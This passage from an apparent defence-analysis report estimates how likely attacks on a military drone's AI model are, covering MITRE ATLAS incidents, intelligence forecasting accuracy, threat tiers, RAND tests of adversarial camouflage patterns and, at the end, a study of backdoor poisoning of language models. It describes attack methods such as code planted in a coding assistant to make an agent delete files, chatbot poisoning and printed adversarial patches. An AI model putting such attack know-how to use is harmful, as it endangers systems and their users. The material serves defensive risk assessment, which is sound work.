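Commercial AI is the only one of the four classes in which people have attacked machine-learning models. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is the natural place to count these attacks, provided the office separates them from demonstrations. Its July 2026 release contains 68 case studies, 18 (26%) labeled "incident" and 50 labeled "exercise". None of the incidents is an attack on a military AI system.

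Even the 18 are a mixed group. In one, security researchers got into the code repository of the face-recognition company Clearview AI. In two others, the attackers used AI only as a tool. One of these involved LameHug, malware that used a language model to write its commands and that Ukrainian authorities attributed to a Russian state group. It targeted Ukraine's security and defence sector, so it could be miscounted as an attack on military AI. Without these three, 15 remain.

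In five of the incidents, someone tried to make a recognition or detection model err, as camouflage would. Their methods were mostly simple. One man wore wigs in his photographs to get past an identity check, filed at least 180 false claims, and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. Makers of phishing sites altered company logos by hand and fooled the model that compares logos, but other parts of the detection system still flagged the pages. A success probability measured on the logo model alone would have been much too high for the whole system, and the same could be true of a drone whose analysts also use radar or intercepted signals.

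Two incidents involved poisoning, and neither needed an insider. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. In the other, somebody flooded a malware-sharing site with altered copies of one program, and security vendors began to classify the copies as dangerous even though most would not run.

The recent incidents are mainly attacks on the software and accounts around a model. In July 2025 an intruder inserted code into an Amazon programming assistant that told an AI agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the code in a release, but a syntax error kept it from running. That September, a counterfeit version of an email tool for AI agents, downloaded more than a thousand times a week, began copying every message to the counterfeiter. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies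 had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers. The last case is a precedent for model theft, though the drone's model does not answer questions from the public.

None of this produces a rate. The 26% depends on how many exercises researchers publish and MITRE chooses to include, so it would fall if researchers doubled their output, even if attackers' behavior stayed the same. MITRE grades techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) announced a filter for sorting them by grade. It also announced monthly releases, so any count taken from ATLAS will soon be out of date.

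Ordinary software has a similar gap between what researchers publish and what attackers use. In the 2010s, defenders saw attackers exploit only about one published software flaw in twenty. This 5% is the chance that anyone exploits a given flaw anywhere, so it doesn't measure the risk to a particular ground station in a particular year. If an office applied it to 40 known flaws in its station and treated them as independent, it would get 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or an 87% chance that attackers exploit at least one of them somewhere, not necessarily at that station. The 5% also predates AI models that can write working exploits.

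Failure also has different consequences for criminals and soldiers. The man with the wigs could file 180 claims and lose little when one failed. A missile crew whose camouflage fails may lose the launcher, so it has more reason to choose a method that does not depend on the drone's model.

### Campaigns that nobody discovered

All four classes, like the programme's own incident record, leave out undiscovered attacks, and defenders discover some kinds of attack more often than others. Suppose a catalogue lists nine attacks that shut systems down and one that quietly altered data. If defenders discover 90% of shutdowns and 10% of alterations, dividing each count by its discovery rate gives an estimate of about ten of each. The estimate for alterations is very rough because it relies on a single recorded attack and a guessed discovery rate.

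This makes attacks that are hard to detect look rarer than they are, and of the three in the drone example, poisoned labels would be the hardest to detect. It can also make attacks look more successful than they are. Far more is written about Stuxnet than about worms that never reached their target, so an analyst who estimated the probability of success from Stuxnet, SolarWinds and Viasat would get 100%. The Amazon case is unusual because the attack failed and the public still learned of it.

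Delayed discovery also distorts trends. A spying campaign that began in 2012 and stayed hidden for ten years could not appear in a study that ended in 2017. By date of attack, MITRE lists three incidents from 2024, six from 2025 and one from 2026. The drop probably reflects the time it takes to discover and catalogue a case. The earlier rise may be due as much to the spread of AI and to more people looking for attacks as to bolder attackers.

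### How the choice of class changes the ranking

The drone office can now replace some of its first guesses with borrowed numbers. An opponent could poison the labels by breaking into the contractor's computers instead of using an insider, so the office can also borrow a rate for break-ins. Suppose state hackers got into 6 of 200 comparable suppliers in one year, or 3%. For the two label rows, the table assumes that every cooperating labeller or intruder succeeds, so the losses are upper limits. The other rows keep the office's original success probabilities, and all rows keep its original figures for capability lost.

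| Attack path | Reference class | Borrowed probability | Expected mission loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned labels | Convicted insiders, with tenfold allowance | 0.04% | at most 0.02% |
| Poisoned labels | State intrusions at small suppliers | 3% | at most 1.5% |
| Patterned camouflage | All wartime attempts to hide vehicles | 95% | 4.8% |
| Patterned camouflage | Patterns designed against a model | 19% | 1.0% |
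| Ground-station intrusion | Border conflicts, per country | 57% | 4.6% |
| Ground-station intrusion | Border conflicts, per station | 14% | 1.1% |

Any of the three attacks can rank as the most likely, depending on which precedents the office counts and how it expresses the rate. Camouflage ranks first if the office counts every wartime attempt to hide a vehicle. The intrusion ranks first if the office counts only camouflage patterns designed against a model and uses the intrusion rate per country. Poisoned labels rank first if the office keeps that narrower camouflage count, uses the intrusion rate per station instead, and takes supplier intrusions as the precedent for poisoned labels.

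The five tests rule out some of these choices. Counting all attempts to hide vehicles fails the cost test, and the per-country figure uses a different unit. The supplier class fails the aim test because most intruders want to steal data. If one in ten would alter it instead, the probability falls to 0.3% and the loss to at most 0.15%. That leaves the intrusion and patterned camouflage at about 1% each, with poisoned labels much lower. However, both camouflage rows describe wartime, and the programme is planning for a year that may stay peaceful.

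Builders of railways and bridges also forecast from reference classes, and they can compare each forecast with the final cost. The drone office will rarely be able to check its forecast for a single system, but a defence ministry could check a borrowed rate across many programmes. If the 0.04% rate for labellers is right, a ministry with fifty such contractors should expect about one cooperating insider in fifty years. Two confirmed cases within five years would be strong evidence that the rate is too low.

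## Judging an opponent's intent and capability from intelligence

Borrowed rates describe what attackers have done to comparable targets, but the drone programme faces one particular neighbour. Intelligence staff can study that neighbour directly, through intercepted messages, satellite photographs, agents' reports and the neighbour's own military journals. They then have to use this material to estimate the probability that the neighbour will attempt each attack.

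Defence analysts usually start from the formula that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent" and used it to discuss Cold War disarmament. If either factor falls to zero, the perceived threat disappears. Singer wanted to reduce capability by placing weapons in the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough notes that the Cold War threat instead vanished because the Soviet Union fell, which removed the intent.

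Singer's product has no time period and no unit, so it isn't a probability. Intent and capability also don't correspond to the probabilities of attempt and success, because capability affects both. A weak opponent is less likely to try an attack and more likely to fail if it tries. If the intelligence staff lower the attempt probability because the neighbour makes poor camouflage patterns, and the engineers lower the success probability for the same reason, the office has counted one weakness twice. It can avoid this by asking the staff whether the neighbour will try, however badly, and giving the engineers a description of the neighbour's skill to test against.

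### From reports to a probability

The staff first ask who could carry out the attack. For patterned camouflage, the neighbour needs people who understand vehicle detectors, a model to practise on and a way to print durable netting. They then ask who would gain from it. Hiding missile launchers helps the neighbour only if it plans to move them where the drones fly. Access matters most for the other two attacks, which require a contact at the labelling contractor or a route into the ground station.

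What the opponent has practised is often the best evidence, because armies seldom use in war what they have never rehearsed. The staff also ask in what situation the opponent would attack, since it may be saving the attack for a war.

The answers become a number when the staff compare how well each report fits the rival explanations. Suppose they start from the office's 20% chance that the neighbour, if it wants to hide vehicles in a war, designs patterns against a model. An agent then reports that an engineer unit has tried patterned nets in front of a captured drone camera. The staff judge that such a report had a 50% chance of reaching them if the neighbour means to field the patterns, and a 10% chance if it does not. The report is therefore five times as likely in the first case:

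prior odds 0.20/0.80 = 0.25; new odds 0.25 × 5 = 1.25; new probability 1.25/2.25 ≈ 56%

In a war, the neighbour has a 95% chance of trying to hide vehicles in some way, which raises the probability that it tries patterned camouflage from 19% to about 53%.

The result depends heavily on the 10% chance of seeing such a report when there is no plan to field the patterns. The neighbour might have staged the trial to make the drone programme waste money on it, or the unit might just be experimenting. If those explanations raise the chance from 10% to 30%, the probability of designed patterns rises only to about 29%, and the probability of a wartime attempt to 28%. The staff should record both figures and the reason for choosing between them.

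### Threat tiers

Analysts often judge who could carry out an attack by sorting attackers into threat tiers based on skill, money and time. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), written by a task force of Pentagon advisers, describes six tiers. Attackers in Tiers I and II mostly exploit known flaws, and those in Tiers III and IV can discover new ones. States in Tiers V and VI create flaws in otherwise well-protected systems, for example by altering hardware before delivery. A Tier VI state can also combine hacking with bribery, blackmail and break-ins, and run many such operations at once.

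RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) uses five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, which describe the resources behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, kept the same definitions:

| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
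| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-backed groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top priorities of the most capable states |

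OC3 includes both insiders and criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment, although insiders have far less money and far better access.

An attacker's tier limits what it can do but doesn't predict which method it will use. The Defense Science Board points out that advanced attackers use the simplest technique that works and keep their best ones hidden. The drone programme's neighbour can probably mount OC4 operations, so it could carry out all three attacks. But it has no reason to spend $10 million on getting in if a stolen password gives it access to the ground station.

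The tiers were designed for ordinary hacking and fit poisoning badly. The task force associated the creation of new flaws with states that can invest billions of dollars and several years. One bribed labeller can introduce a flaw into a model that learns from outside data for far less money, and Twitter users did so to Microsoft's Tay with no budget. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence methods highly feasible at every level from OC1 up, though they were judging the theft of AI research secrets, not sabotage.

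RAND also published feasibility scores from 1 to 5 for each combination of attack and level, but these are not ready-made likelihoods. In the 2024 report, a score combines the chance that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker would accept the cost and risk if the attack were necessary for stealing model weights. The scores therefore apply only to an attacker who already wants the weights. They also assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security, and a military ground station should be better protected than that. RAND found that experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels, and that most considered the feasibility of AI-specific attacks very uncertain. The scores are therefore least reliable for a state attacking a model, which is the threat the drone programme faces.

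### Why intent is harder to judge

Capability usually changes slowly, because a state has to build factories, train people and hold exercises, and much of this is visible. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents to examine how British and American observers judged Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence agencies tended to infer intentions from military inventories, which they could count and follow over time. Political leaders relied more on their own theories and on vivid impressions, such as those from meeting the other side's leaders. She did not assess which group was more accurate. But her findings show that an estimate of intent may rest on the same evidence as an estimate of capability, in which case multiplying the two counts that evidence twice.

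An opponent's intent can change within hours, and the opponent may not have formed it yet. Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, described the second problem in CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, using an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Either the Soviets had decided and the analysts knew too little about it, or they had not decided and there was nothing to know. His analysts still had to give their best judgment of the chances. In the drone example, no agent can discover the neighbour's decision to poison the labels if its intelligence service has not yet thought of doing so.

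The contrast between intent and capability is weaker for attacks on AI than for tanks, because the capability is harder to see. Satellites can photograph tanks in garrisons, but a camouflage pattern is a computer file until somebody prints it. In 2013 the Defense Science Board put the price of ready-made hacking toolkits at $40 to $4,000, and satellites can't detect a purchase like that. The neighbour would need time to print netting for hundreds of vehicles and train crews to use it, and the staff can watch for both activities. They might see no preparation at all if the neighbour bribed one labeller.

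Analysts also misjudge intent by assuming that the opponent thinks as they do, a mistake known as mirror-imaging. In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis observed that one side may see a reward where the other sees a punishment. The Defense Science Board warned DoD not to expect rivals to follow American rules, such as those on using outside groups to carry out attacks. Mirror-imaging can make an estimate too high or too low. The programme's engineers, who are fascinated by patterns designed to fool detectors, may expect the neighbour to use them when it would settle for smoke. They may also dismiss bribery because their own service would never approve it.

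Analysts can also misjudge an opponent by holding a fixed picture of it. Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet agents got 16 bugged typewriters into the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. The bugs transmitted nearly every keystroke. Because the Soviets had long planted microphones, the Americans assumed they used nothing else. According to the Defense Science Board, the United States learned of the operation from an allied service. Even after that tip, about 25 engineers had to work six days a week with X-ray equipment to find the modification.

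### Seven terms for likelihood

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that a planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for the assessment had meant odds of about 30%, and Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. US agencies now have a standard vocabulary. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. It gives seven ranges, each with two permitted terms:

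| Term | Alternative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI separates likelihood from confidence, which reflects the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgment. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They can judge an attack very unlikely but have low confidence in that judgment, and a test office should read this as a low probability that one new report could change a lot. ODNI also asks analysts to state the assumptions their argument depends on, assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name indicators that would alter the judgment.

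The scale is finer at the ends than DoD's acquisition matrix, but it has no term for anything below 1%, such as the 0.04% yearly chance of a disloyal labeller. A former practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls the scale cumbersome and says analysts seldom consult it in daily work. If so, a tester who reads "unlikely" in an email shouldn't assume it means 20% to 45%.

### How accurate such judgments have been

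A standard term makes a judgment clear but not necessarily correct, and most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021). *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, by Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, reports that many people in the US agencies resist such measurement and prefer critical reviews of the analysis.

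Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts in a Canadian government unit had written about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. One forecast, for example, gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts determined what had happened, and 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%.

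The forecasts were also well calibrated, though they tended to be underconfident. Events the analysts rated as likely occurred even more often than they predicted. Mandel and Barnes's correction would change a stated 75% to 90% and a stated 25% to 10%. The analysts were most cautious on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers.

In a second study, Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 forecasts expressed in words and converted the words to probabilities. They could score only 2,013, because the rest were too vague. The scored forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination (telling events that will happen from those that won't), along with some underconfidence. The reports' most prominent judgments were as accurate as the rest, so easy topics did not explain the result.

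Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found nearly the opposite. He collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners, who were attending four defence colleges and schools. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 58% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

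Friedman used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, worse than if they had always answered 50%, because they were too confident. The Canadian forecasts in the 2014 study scored 0.074.

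The officials also tended to believe false statements (false positives). Friedman asked some of them whether, for example, Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The average estimates for each pair should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they came to 110%. The drone office could get a similarly inflated estimate if it asked only how likely the neighbour is to use patterned camouflage. It should instead ask the staff to divide 100% among patterned nets, ordinary nets, smoke, decoys and no concealment, after deciding which category each combination belongs to.

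Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274. Nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. The participants who did the reading still scored worse than if they had answered 50% every time. A short briefing is therefore worth giving, but it doesn't make an overconfident official a reliable forecaster.

### Why the studies disagree

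The 15 Canadians were specialists, usually with postgraduate degrees, writing about their own region. Friedman's officials had much more varied jobs and answered 30 to 40 questions on military, economic and political affairs. Most of the questions were about facts, such as whether NATO spends more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but the officials were even more overconfident on questions about the future. The Canadians also had some choice over what to forecast, whereas the officials had to answer the questions they were given.

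Review may matter just as much. Managers checked each of the Canadian analysts' forecasts, other experts usually commented, and the analysts had to defend their judgments. The survey instead recorded officials' first intuitions, and the only consequence for them was private feedback. Friedman presents his results as evidence about intuition, not about finished intelligence.

Differences in scoring explain less of why Mandel's analysts outperformed the experts in academic studies. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and those without a number. When they put the ambiguous ones back, the Brier score rose only to 0.090, and treating the unnumbered ones as 50% raised it to 0.097. Friedman objects that earlier studies covered small groups, often in a single office, which is a fair reason not to assume that every agency is as good as this one. Mandel, writing in Policy Options,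 distrusts quick explanations for his analysts' better performance because the studies differ in so many ways.

No one has assigned the same questions to the same people with and without review, so we don't know how much each difference contributes. The drone office can still reasonably treat a colonel's answer in a meeting like one of Friedman's survey responses and give more weight to a written estimate that several specialists have critically reviewed.

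### Rare and secret attacks

Neither result carries over easily to attacks on military AI. The Canadian forecasts were not mainly about rare events. The variance that Mandel and Barnes report implies that the forecast outcomes occurred either about 40% or about 60% of the time. An analyst who separates such cases well may still be unable to tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance. In the 2017 study, forecasts at the extremes (5% or less, or 95% or more) discriminated less well than the others, which is a reason for caution when estimating small probabilities.

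Mandel and Barnes also left out conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the judgments in the 2014 study. "If war breaks out, the neighbour will try to delete the model's marks" is a conditional forecast, so the good Canadian record is not direct evidence of how accurate it is likely to be.

Friedman's advice to pull extreme answers toward the middle would make estimates of rare attacks worse. He suggests treating something that seems unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. If a ministry with fifty labelling contractors applied this to the chance that someone tries to bribe any given contractor in a year, it would expect about twenty attempts annually. The correction suits questions whose answers are often surprising. For rare attacks, an overconfident estimate should move toward the borrowed base rate, which may be far below 10%.

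The spread of nuclear weapons is a closer parallel because it also involved rare, secret government decisions about new technology. Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Almost 80% of those he could test were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, an improvement he attributes to learning from the early failures.

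Analysts of attacks on AI are probably still at the early stage, and they may find it harder to learn than nuclear analysts did, because a poisoned model, unlike a nuclear test, may never be discovered. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so intelligence agencies may have classified records that let their analysts check judgments against outcomes outsiders can't see. Practice won't remove the difficulty of foreseeing how new technology will break trends, since CIA's *Limits of Prediction* counts breaks in trend among the insuperable limits on forecasting.

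### What classification hides from testers

The people who plan the drone's tests often lack clearance for the reports behind an estimate. They may learn only that the threat to the labels is rated moderate. They can't tell whether that rating comes from an intercepted order, a single doubtful agent or the general belief that the neighbour is capable. They also can't spot a technical mistake, such as assuming that the neighbour needs a copy of the model when a similar public one would do.

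Besides secrecy, another obstacle is that analysts' numerical forecasts can be missing from the finished reports. The Canadian analysts' numbers appeared only in internal drafts, so even readers with full clearance saw the forecasts expressed only in words.

The office can ask for a version that protects sources and keeps the structure of the judgment. For the ground station, it might read: "In a year of war, the neighbour is unlikely (about 35%) to try to delete the model's marks. Confidence is low because the evidence comes from one type of source. The judgment assumes that the neighbour knows how much the analysts rely on the marks. Discovery of an intruder in the video system would raise the probability." A tester can use this version and tell the intelligence staff if the assumption is wrong. At least one engineer on the programme should also have clearance to read the full estimate.

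### Planning on capability alone

Some planners prefer to ignore intent and prepare for whatever the opponent could do. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld took this approach to ballistic missiles. According to a Cato Institute paper, the commission noted that any of several hostile states could decide to acquire the means to inflict major destruction on the United States and have them within five years. The approach makes sense when an opponent can change its mind faster than the defender can build a defence. A check on training labels has to be in place before the model learns from them, so a warning just before a war comes too late. More frequent spot checks of drone video can begin within days, so the office can wait for signs of intent before paying for them.

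If the office assumes the neighbour will attempt any attack it can carry out, nearly every attack counts as likely. The neighbour can carry out all three, so the probability of each attempt becomes 100%. With the office's first guesses for success and damage, the expected mission loss is 20% for poisoned labels, 8% for the intrusion and 5% for camouflage. Poisoned labels rank first by a wide margin, although no report indicates that the neighbour has ever considered them. US agencies made a related mistake when they overpredicted the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because they focused on what states could build.

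The office can still use capability to limit an estimate by considering how many operations the opponent can run. RAND judges that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Suppose the neighbour can run 20, and the army and its allies have 400 targets of similar value. The average chance of attack is then 5% per target per year. The ground station may be more attractive than average, but the neighbour can't give every target high priority.

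The Defense Science Board proposed isolating enough forces for a few essential missions, perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, and relying partly on deterrence for the rest, because the country could not afford to protect everything against the most capable attackers. This is capability-based planning, with protection limited to the forces whose loss would have the worst consequences. A drone programme could apply the same approach to the few aircraft that watch for missile launchers.

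### The three attacks in peace and in war

For each attack, the office now asks the staff to estimate the probability of an attempt in a year that stays peaceful and the probability in a year of war.

In peacetime, the neighbour would gain little from using camouflage that defeats the model, and would reveal the method by doing so. It might still test a pattern near the border to see whether the drones react, and the staff estimate a 3% chance of this. For wartime, they use the 53% estimate derived from the agent's report.

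For the ground station, the staff estimate the chance of an attempted break-in separately from the chance that its aim is to delete marks. They give a 60% chance that the neighbour tries to break in during a peaceful year, but only a 3% chance that such an attempt is meant to delete anything, since a spy wants the video to continue. Multiplying the two gives about a 2% chance of an attempt to delete marks. In war the estimates are 70% and 50%, which give 35%. The same access can be used for spying or deletion, so finding an intruder in peacetime would be a reason to raise the wartime figure.

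In a war, the neighbour would have a stronger motive to tamper with the labels but less time to do it. For a peaceful year, the staff estimate a 4% chance that it approaches a labeller and a 25% chance that, if it did, it would want the labels changed and not just copied. For a year of war they halve the first figure and double the second, so the estimated chance of an approach aimed at changing the labels is 1% in either year.

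| Attack path | Attempt, peaceful year | Attempt, year of war | Expected loss, peaceful year | Expected loss, year of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned labels | 1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Patterned camouflage | 3% | 53% | 0.15% | 2.7% |
| Ground-station intrusion | 2% | 35% | 0.16% | 2.8% |

In peacetime, the three losses are too close together to rank, and all three attempts have "almost no chance" on ODNI's scale. In war, the losses from camouflage and the intrusion are each more than ten times the loss from the labels, but the numbers don't show which of the two is larger.

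To get a single planning figure for each attack, the office needs the chance of war. If that is 10%, the attempt probability is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 53%, or 8%, for camouflage and about 5% for the intrusion. With a 30% chance of war, the figures rise to 18% and 12%. The office's first guesses of 60% and 50% would be too high even for a year of war. The chance of war is also the input with the best track record, because the Canadian analysts answered that kind of question well.

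The table understates the danger from poisoned labels, since the neighbour would tamper with them in peacetime and benefit in war. If the model has learned from five years of labels, with a 1% chance of an attempt each year, the chance of at least one attempt by the time war begins is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With the same guesses for success and damage, the expected wartime loss is then about 1% rather than 0.2%. The staff should look for signs that the neighbour approached the contractor's employees in any year from which the model has training data, including the years before the drones entered service.

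## Measuring what an attack costs and how often it works

The intelligence staff have estimated how likely the neighbour is to try each attack, but the success probabilities in the drone programme's tables are still first guesses. The engineers can replace these guesses with measurements from attacks on a copy of their own system, or with results from published tests. A test also gives some idea of what the attack would cost the neighbour, which affects whether the neighbour would choose it.

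A successful demonstration proves that the attack is possible. Its cost is an upper limit for an attacker who starts with the same knowledge and access, because that attacker could repeat the work for the same amount or less. The demonstration also yields a success rate, but only for the conditions tested. If a pattern hides a vehicle on 18 of 20 flights at noon, engineers still know little about how often it would work at dusk.

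A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another team might succeed with more time or a better idea. When Zhang and colleagues repeated published attacks for their RAND study of military AI, many worked but some did not, and they suspected that the original researchers had picked their best examples.

### What laboratory tests leave out

Most demonstrations of attacks have taken place in laboratories where researchers control the data and can see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). An opponent has to gain that control and access first, and must also spend other resources that researchers don't.

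| Cost | In a typical laboratory test | For the neighbour in the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Researchers have the model | It must steal the model or build a substitute |
| Access | Researchers feed images straight into the model | It can change only what the camera sees, unless it breaks in |
| Data | Public image collections | It needs pictures of its own vehicles from the right height |
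| Computing | Researchers use their own machines | Small for a state |
| Time | Researchers can retry until the attack works | The attack must work on the day, against the model then in use |
| Exposure | None | A failed attempt can cost it an agent, a method or a launcher |

The upper limit covers only what the researchers paid for. If they spent $5,000 on computing and had the model for free, the neighbour would pay $5,000 plus the cost of getting the model. If stealing it costs $2 million, the published figure is about 0.25% of the total.

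### RAND's experiments

In the scenario from Zhang and colleagues' December 2022 study, one side hides a valuable vehicle and the other searches for it with cameras, radar and intercepted radio signals. AI sorts the data, and people check what it finds.

They first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a small classifier on about 60,000 tiny public pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars and dogs, and it identified 73% of new pictures correctly. They then attacked it with five levels of knowledge:

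| What the attacker had | Accuracy lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (white-box) | 65 points | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 63 points | 10% |
| Its design only | 58 points | 15% |
| Its training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 55 points | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so even the black-box attack left the classifier nearly useless. Keeping everything about the model secret preserved only ten points of accuracy. The RAND team mentions one possible reason: the pictures are so alike that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the target. Secrecy may help more for a model trained on an army's own drone video, but the programme would have to measure that.

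To defend against theft, the team split the training data among three models, so that the defender could switch to a spare if somebody stole the first. Each model had less data to learn from, and the three did worse under black-box attack, scoring 10% to 12% compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

The attacker in this experiment could change every pixel of an image. In a war, that would require breaking into the network that carries the images, and an intruder with that access could do more destructive things. The team therefore tested printed patterns outdoors. They drove a Jeep around a desert site, with and without patterns attached, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet, and ran the video through three detection models. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of the models, which is the best case for the attacker.

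When the team inserted the patterns digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. Printed patterns were much less effective. At about 100 feet they caused errors, in one example leading the models to mark the Jeep as two objects. Above that height they stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimated that an attacker might need patterns the size of a football field to defeat surveillance from realistic distances.

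They also calculated that a pattern that works on 99% of video frames would still let the model identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, because the camera records 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the model will often make the same error in both. Over a 30-second pass of 900 frames, the vehicle would have a 0.01% chance of escaping notice if errors were independent (0.99⁹⁰⁰), but a 99% chance if the model made the same error in every frame or in none. The drone office should therefore measure how often a vehicle goes unnoticed for a whole pass rather than in a single frame.

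For radar, the team simulated foot-wide metal reflectors on top of vehicles. The reflectors cut the model's detection score from 57 to 32 out of 100, but retraining the model brought it back to 56. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. On a real radar image, the reflectors would also show up as bright spots, drawing attention to the place the attacker wanted to hide.

The voice experiment compared an AI-specific attack with ordinary tricks. A model that identifies speakers of Mandarin was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. The AI-specific attack, designed with machine-learning methods, reduced this to 70%. Adding plain static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate by about a tenth, which listeners don't notice, reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI-specific attack, which was built to fool transcription, not speaker identification.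 But that attack also failed when the team sent it over a real radio.

RAND found the models easy to fool but still rated the risk lower than earlier research had, because an attacker in the field often has a cheaper way to hide things and the defender could check a second sensor. The evidence for the cheaper alternative is good for voices but weaker for vehicles, because the team never flew the drone over a Jeep under an ordinary net. The study also left out decoys and attacks delivered by hacking, and the team warned that its findings could change as attacks improved.

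### Printed patterns since 2022

Two trials from 2026 had different results for patterns seen from the air. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, the researchers again had full knowledge of the detector. In computer tests, strips laid around the car worked best, lowering the detector's confidence by about 86%. Outdoors, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof worked better than the strips, lowering confidence by roughly 66% to 80%.

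The patch hides the car only if it lowers the score below the level at which the system marks an object. A car that normally scores 0.9 would score between about 0.18 and 0.31 with the patch. If the system marks everything above 0.25, it would miss the car under some conditions and find it under others.

The other trial, in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect from printed decals. Its upper bound on the success rate was 13.3%, which is the 95% bound that 21 failures in a row would give. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, which is below that bound, so the trial was too small to show that the simulation was wrong. One reason it is hard for such decals to work is that few pixels cover them. In the simulated images, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide was only about 36 pixels across. RAND's 100-foot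 limit therefore depends on the camera. With a zoom lens, a drone could be fooled by a pattern from much higher up.

The decal researchers also compared each pattern with another printed object of the same size. Most of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof. Beyond that effect, the pattern itself added at most 2.6 percentage points on any of the four detectors in the simulation. Many success rates in this field would shrink if researchers measured them this way.

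Suppose the drone office flies 40 passes over vehicles with patterned nets and 40 over vehicles with plain sheets of the same size. The model misses 14 of the first group (35%) and 10 of the second (25%). Without the plain sheets, the office would report a success rate of 35%. The pattern's estimated effect is the difference between the groups, 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +30. That range includes both no effect and the office's first guess of 20%. To narrow it to 5 points either way, the office would need about 640 passes over each group. That many would be practical only if it ran most of them in simulation and used real flights to check the simulation.

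Attackers may also get better patterns. *VFACamou* (2026) presents a method for designing camouflage clothing that hides people from drones, and reports that it significantly lowers detection rates on several models. Older patterns were easy for people to spot, but this one is also meant to deceive human observers. If it succeeds, it would weaken RAND's argument, because an army that has to buy camouflage anyway could use the same cloth to hide from both people and models.

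### How little poisoned data is enough

Poisoning has become easier, at least on paper, for an attacker who can get into the training data. Earlier experiments on language models assumed an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, so larger models would need more poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

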